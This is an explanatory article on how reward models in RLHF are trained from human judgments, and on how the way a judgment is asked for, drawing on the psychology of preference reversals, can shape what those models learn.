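# How Question Format and Instructions Shape the Preferences That Reward Models Learn

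## How human judgments are turned into a reward model

A reward model is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, which should be higher for answers that people like better. Developers train it on people's judgments of answers. They then train a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and other chatbots, to write answers that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful reply, but most people can look at two replies and say which they prefer.

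Psychologists have shown that the preferences people state depend partly on how they are asked. If that holds for judgments of AI answers, a reward model trained on those judgments will reflect both how the question was asked and what the person prefers. Where this could happen depends on the procedure.

The modern method of learning a reward model from human judgments goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and marked the better one, usually within five seconds. About an hour of these comparisons was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The team asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found comparing easier in some tasks, and the comparisons were just as useful for learning.

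### One judgment, from prompt to label

Three years later, a team at OpenAI applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reproduces a post from a nervous 20-year-old who is cycling to the beach the next day for a first date and wants tips. One model's summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and includes a question about what to bring. Another model's summary mentions that he is cycling there and is nervous.

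Suppose an annotator, a person paid to judge model answers, receives this pair. Before seeing the post, the annotator writes down what each summary seems to mean. The annotator then reads the post and rates, on a nine-point scale, how confident they are that one summary is better than the other. The instructions list six qualities to consider, from capturing the essence of the post to matching its style, with more weight on those near the top. The reward model is trained only on which summary the annotator preferred.

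When several annotators compared the same pair of summaries, they agreed with one another 72% of the time, almost as often as the researchers agreed among themselves (73%). If every pair were equally hard, 72% agreement would mean that about 83 annotators in 100 pick the same summary. Taking the majority of three annotators raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but the team usually collected only one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons.

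### From choices to scores

To build the reward model, engineers take a language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the network until its numbers fit the labels. That requires an assumption about how scores give rise to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952. For a prompt *x* and answers *A* and *B*, with *r* for the score, it reads

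$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A)-r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as the gap widens. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference in Elo points used to estimate the chance that one player beats another.

Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers and 60 choose *A*. Solving the formula for the gap gives the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A 90% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 2.2. The reward model reaches such gaps by minimising a loss, a number that measures how badly its predictions fit the labels:

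$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\big].$$

Here θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters, *y_w* for the answer the annotator chose, *y_l* for the one the annotator rejected, and 𝔼 for the average over all comparisons. With the 60–40 split, a gap of zero gives an average loss of 0.693. A gap of 2.2 gives 0.984, because the model assigns a low probability to the answer that 40 people chose. The loss is lowest, at 0.673, when the gap is 0.41.

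That figure measures how often people chose *A*, not how strong their preferences were. If sixty people strongly prefer *A* and forty strongly prefer *B*, the gap is the same as when a hundred people find the answers almost equal and choose nearly at random. Since most real pairs get only one vote, the network has to estimate even the 60% by pooling similar pairs.

The formula also doesn't determine which score counts as zero. Scores of 0.41 and 0 predict the same choices as scores of 7.41 and 7, because adding a constant to both doesn't change the difference between them. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, since annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. Developers therefore set zero by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged 0. A score of 2 therefore doesn't show on its own that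 an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not a measure of anything absolute.

None of this is free of assumptions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists four:

- preferences are transitive, so that whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C;
- a single number captures them;
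- only the difference between two scores matters;
- judgments of different pairs are independent, with no effect of who the annotator was.

The same guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. Christiano and colleagues corrected for one weakness in the formula from the start. When the rewards of two clips differ by 5, the formula predicts that a person picks the worse clip less than 1% of the time, but people make mistakes at a steady rate however obvious the choice. The team therefore assumed that 10% of all answers were random.

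When annotators give each answer a score of its own, the natural loss is the squared error of ordinary regression:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(r_\theta(x_i,y_i)-s_i\big)^2,$$

where *s_i* is the score that answer *i* received. If three annotators give an answer 5, 4 and 4, the best-fitting reward is their mean, 4.33. Now the zero point comes from the rating scale, and so do the habits of the people using it. An annotator who adds a point to everything raises the learned reward, whereas in a comparison the extra point cancels. The loss also treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5, whether or not the annotator meant them that way.

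### The formats in use

Elicitation format here means everything about how developers ask for a judgment: the kind of answer they require, the question, the instructions and the screen layout. The main kinds of answer are described below.

| Format | What the annotator does | What training usually keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Binary choice | Picks the better of two answers | The choice |
| Graded comparison | Marks how much better one answer is, or how sure the annotator feels | The direction of the choice |
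| Score | Rates one answer, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 7 | The number, or a pair built from two numbers |
| Ranking | Puts several answers in order | Every pair that the order implies |
| Thumbs up or down | Approves or rejects one answer | One yes-or-no label |
| Rubric | Checks one answer against a written list of weighted criteria | The weighted total |

Rankings produce many comparisons for little labeling effort. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper that introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt, which yielded six to 36 pairs per prompt. The contractors also rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 7, but the reward model's loss uses only the pairs.

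According to Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common practice is to reduce graded comparisons to a chosen and a rejected answer, so that "much better" and "slightly better" count the same. When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to keep the strength of preference by adding a term to the loss that required a wider gap in score where annotators had reported a bigger difference. It dropped the term for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

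The same grade need not mean the same thing when it comes from different groups of annotators. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had three to five people grade each of some 40,000 pairs of answers from −3 (the first is much better) to +3 (the second is much better), with no option for a tie. The team kept the three grades closest to each other, averaged and rounded them, and excluded pairs that came out at zero from training. Grades clustered around −2 and +2 in the parts of the dataset that one labelling company handled, but around zero in the multilingual part, which a different company handled. The team suspects that the first company may have trained its annotators, openly or not, to give stronger verdicts, though the multilingual prompts may also have been easier.

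Rubrics split one judgment into several, one for each criterion. Lambert gives the example of a request for five obscure artifacts for a museum exhibit. Its rubric has hard rules, such as including exactly five artifacts from different cultures, and softer principles, such as using language that stimulates curiosity. A judge marks each criterion, and the weighted sum of the marks can serve as the reward without a separate reward model.

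That judge is usually an AI judge, a language model doing the annotator's job. It can work in any of the formats and also receives instructions. One widely used prompt instructs the judge to compare two answers for helpfulness, accuracy, depth and several other qualities, and to ignore their order and length. Lambert says one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while a label from an AI judge costs less than a cent. His rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise and more bias.

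By 2026, human judgments have disappeared from part of this work. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check the result, for instance against a known solution, and developers use the outcome as the reward. But developers may also want to reward qualities other than correctness, and *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) mentions style, consistency and length. Many other tasks have no checkable result. Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story, where creativity, pace and plot are matters of preference. They point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data despite having the strongest models. Lambert reports that leading companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. The companies do not disclose how much of it they use in any current model.

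### Training the language model against the scores

A reward model has two standard uses. The simpler is best-of-N, which samples *N* answers from the language model and returns the one with the highest score.

$$y^{*}=\arg\max_{y\in\{y_1,\dots,y_N\}} r(x,y)$$

The language model itself stays as it was. The alternative is to change it, by reinforcement learning, so that high-scoring answers become more probable. Left to itself, this process drifts towards odd text that scores well, so developers charge a price for moving away from the original model:

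$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the original. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how differently the two distribute their probability over answers, and is zero when the distributions are identical. β sets how strongly divergence is penalized. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and keeps its answers close to those the reward model was trained on. They calculate that picking the best of 512 summaries gives a divergence of 5.2 from the original model, while their final trained models reached 14 and 18.

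Annotators preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate such references.

Both methods depend only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt, so the missing zero point doesn't affect them. Errors in those differences do matter, because best-of-N returns the top-scoring answer even when its lead is small.

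### The assumption about the question

According to Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, this process assumes that human preferences exist, that they can be quantified and measured, and that a higher score means better behaviour. Using a single format adds the narrower assumption that one question, asked in one way, recovers a preference that existed before anyone asked and would have been the same if the question had been asked in another, equivalent way.

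If a question format biases all annotators in the same direction, collecting more data does not reduce the bias. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the related point that pooling many people's comparisons does not produce a neutral "human preference", because the score also reflects how the developers sampled the comparisons and modelled the labels.

The reward is *r*(*x*, *y*), a function of a prompt and an answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes preference labels as judgments that people make under instructions, in a cultural context and under time pressure, and contrasts them with the labels in a mathematical dataset. The formula has no term for the instructions, the context or the time pressure. If any of these changes which answer the annotator prefers, training can only reflect the change in the answers' scores.

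## Preference reversals in the psychology of choice

In the late 1960s, psychologists began testing whether the way a question is asked can change what people say they prefer. They mostly used gambles, because a gamble has few parts and its average payoff is easy to calculate. By 1968, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic of the Oregon Research Institute had noticed that people relied mainly on the chances of winning and losing when they chose between bets or rated how attractive a bet was, but mainly on the sums of money when they priced a bet. If so, there should be pairs of bets where the same person chooses one but puts a higher price on the other.

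### The experiments with bets

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, looked for such pairs. In one of them, the safe bet offers a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offers a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs, or expected values, are almost the same:

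$$\text{safe bet: } 0.99\times 4-0.01\times 1=\$3.95 \qquad \text{long shot: } 0.33\times 16-0.67\times 2=\$3.94$$

In the first experiment, 173 male students saw a series of paired bets and picked the one in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. For each bet, they imagined owning a ticket for it and named the lowest price at which they would sell the ticket.

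The students picked the safe bet 51% of the time. In 83% of those cases, they later asked a higher price for the long shot. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had picked the safe bet. When students had picked the long shot, they asked a higher price for the safe bet only 6% of the time.

Careless answers would produce some inconsistency too, so Lichtenstein and Slovic worked out how much. Let *p* be the probability that a person truly prefers the safe bet, *r* the chance of reporting the wrong preference when choosing, and *s* the chance of doing so when pricing. The two kinds of inconsistency then have these probabilities:

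$$P(\text{choose safe, price long shot higher})=p(1-r)s+(1-p)r(1-s)$$

$$P(\text{choose long shot, price safe higher})=pr(1-s)+(1-p)(1-r)s$$

The observed frequencies were 42.5% and 3.1%. Fitting the model to all the answers requires *p*(1−*p*) to be about 0.29, which is impossible because that product can't exceed 0.25. It reaches 0.25 when *p* is one half, but the model then predicts equal frequencies whatever the error rates, and the first observed frequency was almost 14 times the second.

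The students in that experiment did not play for real money, but 14 students in a later one did. They received long individual instructions and priced their bets under a rule that economists still use. The player names a price, and a roulette wheel then determines an offer. If the offer is at least as high as the price, the player sells the bet for the amount offered; otherwise the player keeps the bet and plays it. Players can lose, but never gain, by misstating what a bet is worth to them. For example, someone who values a bet at $4 but asks $6 would miss the chance to sell it for $5.

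Six of the 14 still reversed every time they could, and five more did so sometimes. Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one student, who had chosen the safe bet (35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points) all three times. He priced it at 400 points each time, but priced the long shot (11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points) at 500, 650 and 550.

Someone with preferences like these can lose money. The student should be willing to buy the long shot for 550 points, swap it for the safe bet, which he likes better, and sell that for 400. He has then lost 150 points, owns nothing, and can start again. The experimenters interviewed 11 of the 14 students and pressed them to remove the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion and three only after hearing about this "money pump". Two refused, insisting that their answers reflected how they felt about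 the bets.

The next test took place on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, where a professional dealer ran the game and players bet their own money. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972) analysed 53 complete games by 44 people, seven of whom were dealers. Games lasted one to four hours, and the largest loss was $82.75. When players had chosen the safe bet, they priced the long shot higher 81% of the time. The opposite reversal occurred 10% of the time.

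The casino game also included bets that lose money on average, and preferences reversed on these too, but in the opposite direction. Players who had chosen the long shot priced the safe bet higher in 76% of cases. This counts against the explanation that people put high prices on long shots only because they enjoy playing and don't want to sell, since with losing bets that taste would work against the effect. This evidence is weaker, though, because Lichtenstein and Slovic had to exclude 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly where a player gave one bet a positive price and the other a negative one.

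Economists were slow to accept these findings. Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, wrote that they had designed their experiments "to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". They listed 13 possible explanations, including poor incentives, confusion, and the experimenters being psychologists, whom students expect to deceive them. They tried to rule out as many of these as they could, but the reversals remained. Among people who chose the safe bet, 56% priced the long shot higher when no money was at stake, and 70% did so when real money was.

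### Procedure invariance

The assumption that these experiments contradict is called procedure invariance: equivalent ways of asking should reveal the same order of preference. For bets, the argument is short. Let *C*(*A*) be the sum of money that a person finds exactly as good as bet *A*. If the person prefers *A* to *B*, then

$$C(A)\sim A\succ B\sim C(B),\qquad\text{so}\qquad C(A)>C(B),$$

where ≻ means "is preferred to" and ∼ means "is as good as". Choices and prices must therefore put the bets in the same order. Standard theories of choice allow people to love risk or hate it, and to misjudge probabilities, but they don't allow those tastes to change with the response mode, the kind of answer that the researcher asks for.

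The argument assumes that people's preferences are transitive and that the price a person states for a bet is the sum they find exactly as good as the bet. Either assumption might be false.

### Prices drawn towards the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic suspected that the reversals came from how people set prices. They argued that a person pricing an attractive bet starts from the amount to win and then adjusts downwards for the chance of losing, usually by too little. A long shot needs a large adjustment, while a safe bet needs hardly any. In the first experiment, students asked on average 7 cents less than the expected value for safe bets and $3.56 more than the expected value for long shots. One student, pricing a long shot with a 7 in 36 chance of winning, defended his price by saying that it was less than half the prize.

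After the casino game, they proposed a more general principle, scale compatibility, which holds that a feature of an option counts for more when it is in the same units as the answer. Prizes and prices are both in dollars, so the prize weighs heavily when people set a price. They expected the same effect to keep a used-car buyer's counteroffer too close to the asking price and to make jury awards follow the sum the plaintiff requested.

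Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman, in *The Causes of Preference Reversal* (1990, reprinted in 2006), found a way to tell bad prices from intransitive preferences. Suppose someone chooses the safe bet but prices it at $3.80 and the long shot at $7. The researchers now ask the person to choose between each bet and a sure $5. There are four possible outcomes:

- The person takes the $5 over the long shot, and also takes it over the safe bet. The $7 price was too high. This accounted for 65.5% of the reversals that the design could classify.
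- The person takes the safe bet over the $5, and also takes the long shot over it. The $3.80 price was too low (6.1%).
- The person takes the $5 over the long shot but the safe bet over the $5. Both prices were wrong (18.4%).
- The person takes the long shot over the $5 and the $5 over the safe bet. The prices agree with these choices, but the choices now run in a circle (10%).

About 84% of the reversals involved an overpriced long shot. The experiment also addressed a technical objection from some economists, who had shown that the roulette-wheel rule may fail to reveal the true values of people who don't maximise expected utility. Tversky and colleagues therefore used the prices only to see which bet a person had ranked higher, so the exact figures didn't affect the payoff.

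Reversals also occurred without any gambling. People chose between payments at different dates, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years, and separately stated the immediate sum each was worth to them. About three-quarters of the choices went to the earlier payment, but in about three-quarters of cases people put a higher price on the later, larger one. Theories about how people handle risk cannot explain this result, but compatibility can, because people state prices in dollars and so give more weight to the size of the payment, which is also in dollars, than they do when choosing.

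### What matters most counts for more in a choice

Compatibility explains errors in prices, but choices have their own bias, which Tversky, Sattath and Slovic described in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They told people that traffic accidents killed about 600 people a year in Israel, and described two safety programmes. One would reduce deaths to 500 a year at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When people simply chose between the programmes, 67% took the one that saved more lives.

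Other people saw the same table with one number missing, such as the cost of the first programme. In this task, called matching, they had to fill in the number that would make the two programmes equally good. Someone who writes $40 million would therefore prefer the second programme when the first costs $55 million. By this test, only 4% favoured the programme that saved more lives.

The first programme saves 70 more lives for $43 million more, or about $614,000 per life. Write *w* for the number of dollars a person is willing to spend to save one life. The person should favour the first programme when

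$$w\times 70 > \$43\text{ million},\qquad\text{that is, when } w>\$614{,}000.$$

If *w* were the same in both tasks, the percentages would be equal. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic concluded that *w* depends on the task, and called this contingent weighting. The most important feature, here lives, has more weight in choice than in matching, which they called the prominence effect. They proposed that people can choose by picking the option that is better on the most important feature, but to fill in a number they have to work out how much of one feature is worth how much of the other.

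In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, Fischer and Hawkins (1993) gave people options that differed on two features, such as price and quality, and had them express their preferences in several ways. People most favored the option that was better on the more important feature when they chose between options or said how strongly they preferred one. They favored it least when they matched options or stated a value in money, and rating scales fell in between. Fischer and Hawkins drew the dividing line between qualitative and quantitative tasks.

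### Judging options together or alone

People see both bets at once when they choose between them, but usually see one at a time when they price them. One of Lichtenstein and Slovic's students said his view of the long shot had changed "because it wasn't being compared with something". In *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) therefore distinguish the response scale from the mode of evaluation, which is whether people see the options together or separately. Preferences can reverse when the mode changes and the scale stays the same.

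Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked students to imagine shopping for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new, and the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both dictionaries and others saw only one, and all said how much they would pay. In another study, students set salaries for two programmers who would use a computer language called KY. The table gives the average amounts.

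| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary, 10,000 entries, like new | $19 | $24 |
| Dictionary, 20,000 entries, torn cover | $27 | $20 |
| Programmer, 10 KY programs, grade average 4.9 out of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| Programmer, 70 KY programs, grade average 3.0 out of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |

The $4 difference between the dictionaries seen alone could have arisen by chance about one time in ten, and so could the gap between the programmers seen together. But the changes between the table's two columns are much too large to be due to chance.

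Hsee's explanation is that some features are hard to evaluate on their own. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but everyone knows that a torn cover is bad. Students therefore price a dictionary mostly by its cover when they see it alone, but can judge its number of entries when they see it next to the other one.

How hard a feature is to evaluate depends on what the judge knows about its range. Hsee and colleagues describe two business-school applicants who score 610 and 590 on an admissions test. A judge who sees only one applicant and knows nothing about the test has no reason to rate a 610 differently from a 590. A judge who knows that the average is 500 thinks both scores are good, while one who knows that the average is 600 thinks 610 is good and 590 is bad.

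Hsee tested this explanation by varying what students knew about distortion ratings. One CD player held five discs and had a distortion rating of 0.003%. Another held 20 discs and had a worse rating, 0.01%. Students who saw both players would pay more for the one with better sound. Among students who saw only one player, those who saw the 20-disc player would pay more. Hsee then told other students that most players had ratings between 0.002% and 0.012%. The reversal disappeared, and students would pay more for the player with better sound whether they saw one player or both. Sound quality presumably mattered as much to these students as to the earlier ones, so the prominence effect alone doesn't explain the result.

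Separate evaluation can even lead people to value a smaller set of goods above a larger one. Hsee (1998) found that people judging each set separately favoured a set of 24 intact pieces of dinnerware over a set with the same 24 pieces, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. When people saw the two sets together, they favoured the larger one.

Comparing options seems to help in the case of the dinnerware, since the larger set contains everything in the smaller one, but other cases are less clear. Hsee and colleagues describe an experiment by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) in which people considered two ways of settling a dispute with a neighbour. In one settlement they would get $600 and the neighbour $800; in the other each would get $500. When people saw both, 75% found the $600 settlement more acceptable. When they rated the settlements one at a time, 71% rated the equal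 split higher. Comparing the settlements lets people see that the equal split would give them $100 less, but it may also distract them from an unfairness in the $600 settlement that they would go on resenting.

### Choosing and rejecting

The question itself can also change which features count, even when people see the same two options and pick one. In *Choosing versus rejecting* (1993), Eldar Shafir had 170 people decide a custody case. One parent was average in every respect. The other had an above-average income and a very close relationship with the child, but had minor health problems and traveled a lot for work. Some participants said which parent should get custody, and others said which parent should be denied it.

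With only two parents, the share of participants who awarded custody to the second parent and the share who denied it should add up to 100%, but they added up to 119%. Shafir again explained this by compatibility, arguing that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and the second parent had more of both.

This finding has replicated less well than the others. FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a replication database, lists two failures and one mixed result. One of the failures comes from Many Labs 2, an international project that gave the custody problem to thousands of people and found a small effect in the opposite direction. Chandrashekar and colleagues (2021) also repeated the original problems and found no consistent support for the finding.

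Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions had changed in meaning. When they had people rate the original traits, the average parent's "average working hours" and "reasonable rapport with the child" were now seen as good rather than neutral. They wrote and preregistered two new versions of the study, using traits that current participants rated as neutral, good or bad. In the first, 71% awarded custody to the mixed parent and 57% denied it, for a total of 128%. The total in the second was 119%.

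That is decent evidence for the effect, though the researcher defending it also discovered it. It also shows how much the effect depends on the materials, since it took a pilot survey to find traits that produced it. The cause is less certain. Another psychologist, Douglas Wedell, argued in 1997 that choosing requires more justification than rejecting and so makes people exaggerate the differences between the options. Shafir and Cheek now think that both mechanisms contribute, along with simple mistakes. Mistakes alone can't explain the effect. If 71% really favoured the mixed parent, only 29% should have denied that parent custody. To raise this to 57%, two-thirds of those asked whom to deny custody would have had to answer the wrong question.

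### Constructed or discovered

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), Slovic argued more generally from this work that people often don't have a ready-made preference to report, so they construct one while answering, from whatever the question makes salient. Tversky and the economist Richard Thaler had illustrated the idea with a joke about three baseball umpires, in which the first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them.

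Slovic sided with the third umpire, but answers can be constructed without being arbitrary. A constructed preference also differs from a non-attitude, which is an answer from someone with no opinion on the matter. The people who judged the traffic programmes presumably cared about both lives and money. But they had no fixed rate for trading one against the other, and the task affected which rate they used.

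Charles Plott, who had failed to discredit the reversals in 1979, offered a rival account in 1996. According to his discovered preference hypothesis, people have consistent preferences but need practice to find out what they are. Their first answers in an unfamiliar task are impulsive. With repetition, real consequences and feedback, their behaviour begins to reflect what they want, and later they learn to account for how other people behave. On this view, most preference reversals occur because people are tested while they are still new to the task.

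Market experiments give Plott some support. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had people price bets in repeated auctions and see the results. The usual reversals appeared at first, but after five rounds of one kind of auction the prices were broadly consistent with the choices. Collins and James (2015) also say that work made reversals less frequent, whereas the changes Grether and Plott made in 1979 had left the effect intact.

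The market people learn in will help to shape their preferences if they are constructing them, but it shouldn't matter much if they are discovering preferences they already had. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden tested this in *Do Anomalies Disappear in Repeated Markets?* (2003), with auctions for lottery tickets. Traders moved their bids towards the price they had just seen, although that price contained no information about how much a ticket was worth to them. People can therefore become more consistent by copying a cue, so convergence in a market doesn't show on its own that the preference existed beforehand.

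That is a serious problem for Plott's account, but it doesn't show that Slovic's is right in every case. Familiar choices with regular consequences may well produce settled preferences, whatever their origin. The market results are also hard to extend to decisions that people make only once, such as awarding custody, or to decisions where nobody learns whether the answer was right.

### When reversals are large and when they are small

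Another reply to the early experiments is that the bets in each pair had almost the same expected value. If a person is close to indifferent, a small effect of the response mode is enough to change which bet they rank higher. This must be partly right, since no way of asking will make people prefer a 99% chance of $4 to a 99% chance of $400.

But people can still prefer one of two options with equal average payoffs. Lichtenstein and Slovic had students rate how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, from 1 (slight) to 4 (very strong). Among students who had chosen the safe bet, the average rating was 3.10 when they later reversed and 3.06 when they didn't. About two-thirds never used the lowest rating. Near-indifference also doesn't explain why the reversals mostly go in one direction. Collins and James attribute reversals to both the response mode and some randomness in people's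 choices.

How often people reverse their preferences depends heavily on the amounts at stake in the pair of bets. In an experiment with 49 pairs, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that the amounts people could lose affected their choices, and the amounts they could win affected their prices. People chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when the safe bet did. The ratio of the two prizes had no effect on choices (a correlation of −0.03), but more people priced the long shot higher when the ratio was larger (0.55). In the pair that produced the most reversals, the long shot had both the larger loss and a much larger prize. The safe bet could win $1.10 or lose 10 cents, and the long shot could win $9.20 or lose $2. Of 66 people, 40 (61%) reversed on this pair, compared with 27% for the average pair.

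The kind of price matters too. In one experiment, people stated the most they would pay for a bet instead of the least they would accept for it. Of those who chose the safe bet, 51% priced the long shot higher, compared with 83% in the experiment that used selling prices, although the two experiments also used different bets and different people. Buying prices for the long shots were no longer too high, averaging 4 cents below expected value. Some of the remaining reversals may be consistent with standard theory, because paying for a bet changes what a person stands to win or lose, which can change which bet they prefer.

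Higher stakes are a less reliable remedy. Real money didn't remove the reversals in the Oregon laboratory or in the casino, and it made them more frequent in Grether and Plott's experiment. Lichtenstein and Slovic concluded that the bias was cognitive, not motivational. Paying people gives them a reason to try harder, but it doesn't help them work out how much a one-in-three chance of $16 is worth.

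## What makes a learned preference an artifact rather than a stable value

Suppose annotators favour longer answers when they compare two side by side, but not when they score answers one at a time. A reward model trained on the comparisons will learn to reward length, and one trained on the scores won't. At least one of these models has learned an artifact, the part of a label or reward that comes from the elicitation format and would change under an equivalent format. Developers usually hope to capture a stable value, a preference that persists over time and across equivalent wordings and response modes.

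A finished dataset rarely shows which of the two it contains, because each annotator normally answers each question once and in one format.

### Four kinds of annotation

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort annotations into four kinds. Their examples come from people who scored the same AI reply more than once on a scale from 1 to 100.

- A non-attitude has no opinion behind it. One annotator gave an ordinary reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.
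- A constructed preference is the kind Slovic described. When a user asked whether Kanye West is a good role model, the AI didn't take a side. One annotator scored this reply 87 and 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced at one moment and evasive at another.
- A measurement artifact comes from a failure in the task, such as a misread scale or an unread answer. One AI merely repeated the user's message, and an annotator scored this 47 and 1.
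- A genuine preference reflects the annotator's values or tastes, though it may not be fully settled. One annotator gave 63 and 85 to a reply that agreed with a political statement about insurrection.

"Measurement artifact" here covers only confusion and carelessness. "Artifact," as defined above, also includes preferences that a careful annotator constructs from whatever the format draws attention to.

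The idea of non-attitudes comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave almost unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri and colleagues don't claim that all annotation is like this. Most annotators probably do have a preference when one answer is clearly better. Ghafouri and colleagues worry more about questions of harm, political neutrality and emotional support, which annotators may be considering for the first time.

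### Tests of consistency

Researchers can find out which kind of annotation they have by asking an annotator two equivalent questions and comparing the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues describe four ways to do this.

| Test | What changes between the questions | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | Only the time | A non-attitude |
| Rewording | The wording, but not the substance | A constructed preference |
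| Order | The positions of the two answers | A shortcut, such as picking whichever comes first |
| Related items | The item, but not the value it concerns | No coherent position, or a real but unsettled one |

Write *r*(*x*, *c*) for an annotator's response to item *x* under condition *c*, which includes the time, the wording and the order. For scores, the annotator's consistency is the share of repeated items on which the two responses lie within some tolerance τ of each other:

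$$\text{consistency}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\,|r(x,c_1)-r(x,c_2)|\le\tau\,\big]$$

Here *X* is the set of repeated items, and **1** equals one when the condition in brackets holds and zero otherwise. The team uses a tolerance of 15 points on a 100-point scale. For choices between two answers, the responses must match, so someone who guesses will be consistent about half the time. An annotator who always picks the answer on the left scores zero on the order test.

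Repeating some items costs little. If five annotators each label 2,000 items at 50 cents per label, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 budget.

A few teams have run such tests on judgments of AI answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They often reversed their choices when they had called one answer "slightly better", and less often when they had called it "much better". The team then evaluated its models only on the "much better" pairs. Lambert reports that most reward models learn from both kinds of pairs and weight them equally.

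People answer some other questions more consistently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two responses were, then repeated some pairs much later in reverse order. The ratings changed by an average of only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. But similarity is a descriptive question, and someone can answer it consistently without having a settled preference between the responses.

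*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) had ten annotators rate 650 items under differently worded instructions. Agreement fell by about 0.07 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. An earlier study the paper cites found a drop from 0.81 to 0.72, even though the annotators had confirmed that the two versions described the same task.

None of these tests will catch an annotator who consistently misunderstands the question. One person may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently and express a real preference, but the preferences are about different things. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, found a similar problem in what 1,500 people wrote about how AI should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by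 49%, but some wanted claims with sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. To find such differences, researchers have to interview annotators or compare how different groups answer several related questions.

### The evidence from PRISM and PluriHarms

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets, one of which was PRISM. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models and rated the replies on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to participants. They received no guidelines on what makes a good reply, and Kirk and colleagues acknowledged that such a demanding scale would add some noise to each person's ratings.

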